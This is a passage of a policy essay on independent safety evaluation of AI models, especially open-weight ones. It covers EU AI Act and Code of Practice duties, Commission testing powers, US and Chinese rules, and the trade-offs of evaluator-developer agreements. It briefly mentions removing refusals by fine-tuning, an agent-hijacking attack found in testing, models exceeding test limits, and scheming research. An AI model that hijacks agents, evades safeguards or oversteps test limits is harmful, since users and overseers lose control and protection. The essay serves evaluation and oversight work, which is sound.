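| Evaluator's right to discuss redactions | METR disclosed the one material edit | Yes | Yes, including their effect on the conclusions |
| Concerns an open-weight release | Yes | No | No |

Of these arrangements, only the gpt-oss review concerned an open-weight release. OpenAI's new agreements focus on models in training and internal use, and Anthropic's models are closed. But a company such as Moonshot could adopt Anthropic's redaction rules for an ordinary pre-release test without inviting anyone into its offices.

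### What European rules require before and after release

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. It presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

training operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens.

GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion parameters per token, so it would reach the threshold after training on about 42 trillion tokens. Larger models, such as Kimi K3, may well reach it after fewer tokens.

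Developers of these models must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights under an open licence doesn't remove these duties. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that open-source developers can be exempt from some documentation requirements unless their model has systemic risk.

The requirement that an outsider run the tests comes from the Code of Practice rather than the Act itself. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant text. Before release, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The evaluators must try to match what a malicious user could get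 out of the model, for example by training it further. For an open-weight model, this should include training away its refusals.

The Code has two exceptions. A signatory can go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip the outside test if the new model is no riskier than a "safe reference model".

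This second exception is narrower than the marginal-risk argument that a model can be released because similar weights are already public. To use it, a signatory must know a good deal about the reference model, including its safety measures. The reference model must also have gone through the Code's full risk process, unless it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. Mistral, a French signatory, therefore probably couldn't skip an outside test just because Kimi K3 was already available.

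After release, signatories to the Code must give independent evaluators free access to the model, which they can do by offering a public download. But evaluators should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, which may not be the one the developer published. Publishing the weights can therefore meet much of the duty to allow testing after release, but not the duty to arrange testing before release.

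The European Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list. TechInformed reports that Meta considered the Code too restrictive, and that companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

### The Commission's power to test models

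Under *Article 92* of the Act (European Commission, text as of 27 July 2026), the Commission can also evaluate a model without the developer's agreement. Its AI Office may do so to check compliance when it can't get enough information by asking, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access.

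The 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed rules for high-risk AI systems but left this power unchanged. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, specifies that the Commission may ask for the weights, the source code and all the access that the developer's employees have. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that would record the tests. If the model is open-weight, the Commission could download the weights itself and use these powers for what the download leaves out.

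The regulation also requires the Commission, when it judges an expert's independence, to consider the expert's contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission would therefore have to consider METR's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI even if it wanted METR to test a DeepSeek model, though those agreements wouldn't automatically rule METR out.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order a developer to keep a model off the market if there is initial evidence of a breach of the Act. For open weights, such an order would have to come before release to have its full effect. The AI Office can also fine developers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum fine for breaching the Act's transparency rules as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies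 to developers of general-purpose models.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so DeepSeek's original R1 has more time than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

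One set of requests asked about independent external evaluations. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests, but the Commission hasn't named them, so it is unclear whether any had to answer questions about outside testing. The Commission's capacity is also limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began.

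### American, Chinese and international commitments

No American state appears to require an outside test before each release. Illinois comes closest with SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and will require large developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. The audit will check whether the company follows the law and its own published safety framework. Because audits are annual, a model could be released months before the next audit.

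*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes weaker laws elsewhere. California's SB 813 sets up a system for approving evaluators but doesn't require developers to use them. The state's earlier SB 53, from 2025, requires large developers to disclose to what extent outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but they may report that none did. Connecticut has a pilot programme, and Virginia is studying the idea. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require an outside assessment every six months.

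China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing before a company offers certain services to the public in China. They regulate services and don't clearly cover publishing weights for download. The export controls China proposed in October 2026 concern permission to export, not independent evaluation.

Voluntary commitments go further, at least in their wording. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force, on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord asks for an independent auditor or evaluator to check whether each company's controls work.

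Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Their absence limits the call's value for open-weight models, since Meta publishes some of these models and most of the leading ones come from China.

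### What Chinese developers have said and done

Z.ai has gone furthest towards outside testing. In May 2024, then called Zhipu, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Signatories promised internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They also agreed to consider evaluations by independent testers or their home governments "as appropriate". Two years later, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights. This gave defenders a head start, but it isn't the same as an independent evaluation with a public report.

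Moonshot has been more open about technical matters. It published tools that help anyone check an installation of its models, and it described its own hacking tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But it announced no outside safety test before releasing Kimi K3.

DeepSeek has disclosed less. Its system card for V3.2, released in December 2025, didn't mention any pre-release safety tests, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them, and Transformer thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous.

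None of this shows that these companies would refuse a request, and evaluators rarely publish whether they made one. They could state in one sentence of each report when they contacted the developer and what reply they received.

### Objections to asking first

Asking for permission can give the developer a veto in practice. An evaluator might delay its test while it waits for an answer, or soften its report because it hopes for access to the next model. If the model is open-weight, the evaluator can avoid this delay by saying in its request that it will test the public weights whatever the answer, and by setting a deadline for comments. The developer can still refuse early access, but the evaluator loses little by asking. The hope of future access is harder to deal with, though it matters less to an evaluator that can download the next model too.

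Publication review is a more serious threat to independence. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the leading companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work and what the public learns. OpenAI's demand for written approval supports this criticism. Evaluators should accept narrow redactions but refuse the developer a general right of approval, as METR did at Anthropic. An evaluator of an open-weight model can also keep two sets of results, one from confidential material and one from the public weights, and promise the developer nothing about the second.

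Some evaluators also accept money. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says payment never depends on the results, but a company could still stop hiring an evaluator whose reports it dislikes. METR accepts free access and usage and refuses payment, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

A partnership can also make a company look safer than the evidence justifies. Readers may take "tested by METR" to mean METR approved the release, although METR never judged whether OpenAI should publish gpt-oss. Large agreements carry the same risk. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs warns that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab".

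Evaluators can reduce this risk by stating prominently what they didn't test and by refusing to give a verdict when they lack the evidence. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 after examining a checkpoint. Such a refusal helps readers only if the evaluator is free to publish it.

Testing before release also takes time, which is hardest on small companies and open projects. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro 99 days after Kimi K3, so a four-week test would take up more than a quarter of the time between the two launches. Developers of open-weight models may also earn little from a model that other companies can host.

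The European Code reduces this burden for some companies. Small developers can ask the AI Office for help, and models no riskier than an assessed reference model don't need a new outside test. The safety chapter's lead drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. But they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, so the burden could spread to less capable models unless the Commission changes the rules. A developer can also save time by letting evaluators start while it is still finishing the model, although some tests may then need repeating.

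Chinese companies have a further reason to hesitate. CAISI's announcement of its 2025 DeepSeek results included an attack on foreign AI by the Commerce Secretary, and the agency's official tasks include assessing "adversary" systems. A Chinese company could reasonably fear that the US government would use the company's answers to justify sanctions. It might also face criticism at home for helping a foreign security agency.

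Early access to the weights would give CAISI little that it couldn't download a few weeks later, so this is a weaker reason to withhold weights than to withhold training data or internal incident reports. Developers could also invite a Chinese group such as Concordia AI, or an institute in a country that both sides trust, instead of an American or British government tester. Foreign readers might doubt a Chinese evaluator's independence, but they could rerun many of its tests once the weights were public.

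### Objections to testing without asking

An evaluator who doesn't contact the developer may make mistakes that one email would have prevented, such as METR's trouble with DeepSeek-V3's tool calls. But published instructions and scores prevent many such errors, and CAISI used them to check its copy of GLM-5.2.

Working with the developer doesn't guarantee a sound test either. OpenAI's own early version of ProtocolQA overestimated its models. In August, OpenAI (2026) also reported that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of a test. The partners' configurations and controls had contributed to these incidents. An evaluator should therefore ask the developer technical questions when it can, but still check the installation.

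Developers can also complain that they had no chance to correct a report before it damaged their reputation. This is a fair complaint about factual errors, and evaluators can meet it by sending a draft with a short deadline for corrections. They don't have to let the developer rewrite the findings. METR (2026) published both its original review of part of an Anthropic risk report and an updated version, and recommended that readers use the original. Publishing both lets readers see what changed after the evaluator heard from the company.

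Another worry is that an evaluator might publish dangerous results without warning. If a model has written a working exploit, the evaluator should warn the company whose software has the flaw before publishing. That company is usually not the model's developer. If the evaluator has found a new way to get biological weapons advice from a model, it can tell the developer privately and leave the method out of its report. It can take both precautions without a contract.

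The developer's interest in being warned doesn't justify an indefinite delay. The Code of Practice lets signatories use a disclosure procedure to hold back an evaluator's findings for up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases. That is a reasonable limit for a flaw in a hosted product. For public weights, waiting helps only if someone can use the time to protect people, for example by adding filters at the largest hosts.

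The last objection is that a developer may not fix a reported problem if it has no working relationship with the evaluator. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows how well such a relationship can work. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product that uses websites for its customers, and later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with an agent-hijacking attack that succeeded about half the time. This could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites.

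OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. AISI also sent the company more than a dozen reports about its protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI changed its policies, engineering and model training in response. An outsider could have reported some of these problems without an agreement, but AISI's work relied partly on non-public versions of the models and on weekly meetings with OpenAI.

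OpenAI could make these repairs because it controlled the product. With an open-weight model, a formal agreement is most useful when the evaluator reports the problem before the weights are public. After release, the evaluator needs only a reliable contact at the company to help it correct its own service and warn other hosts.
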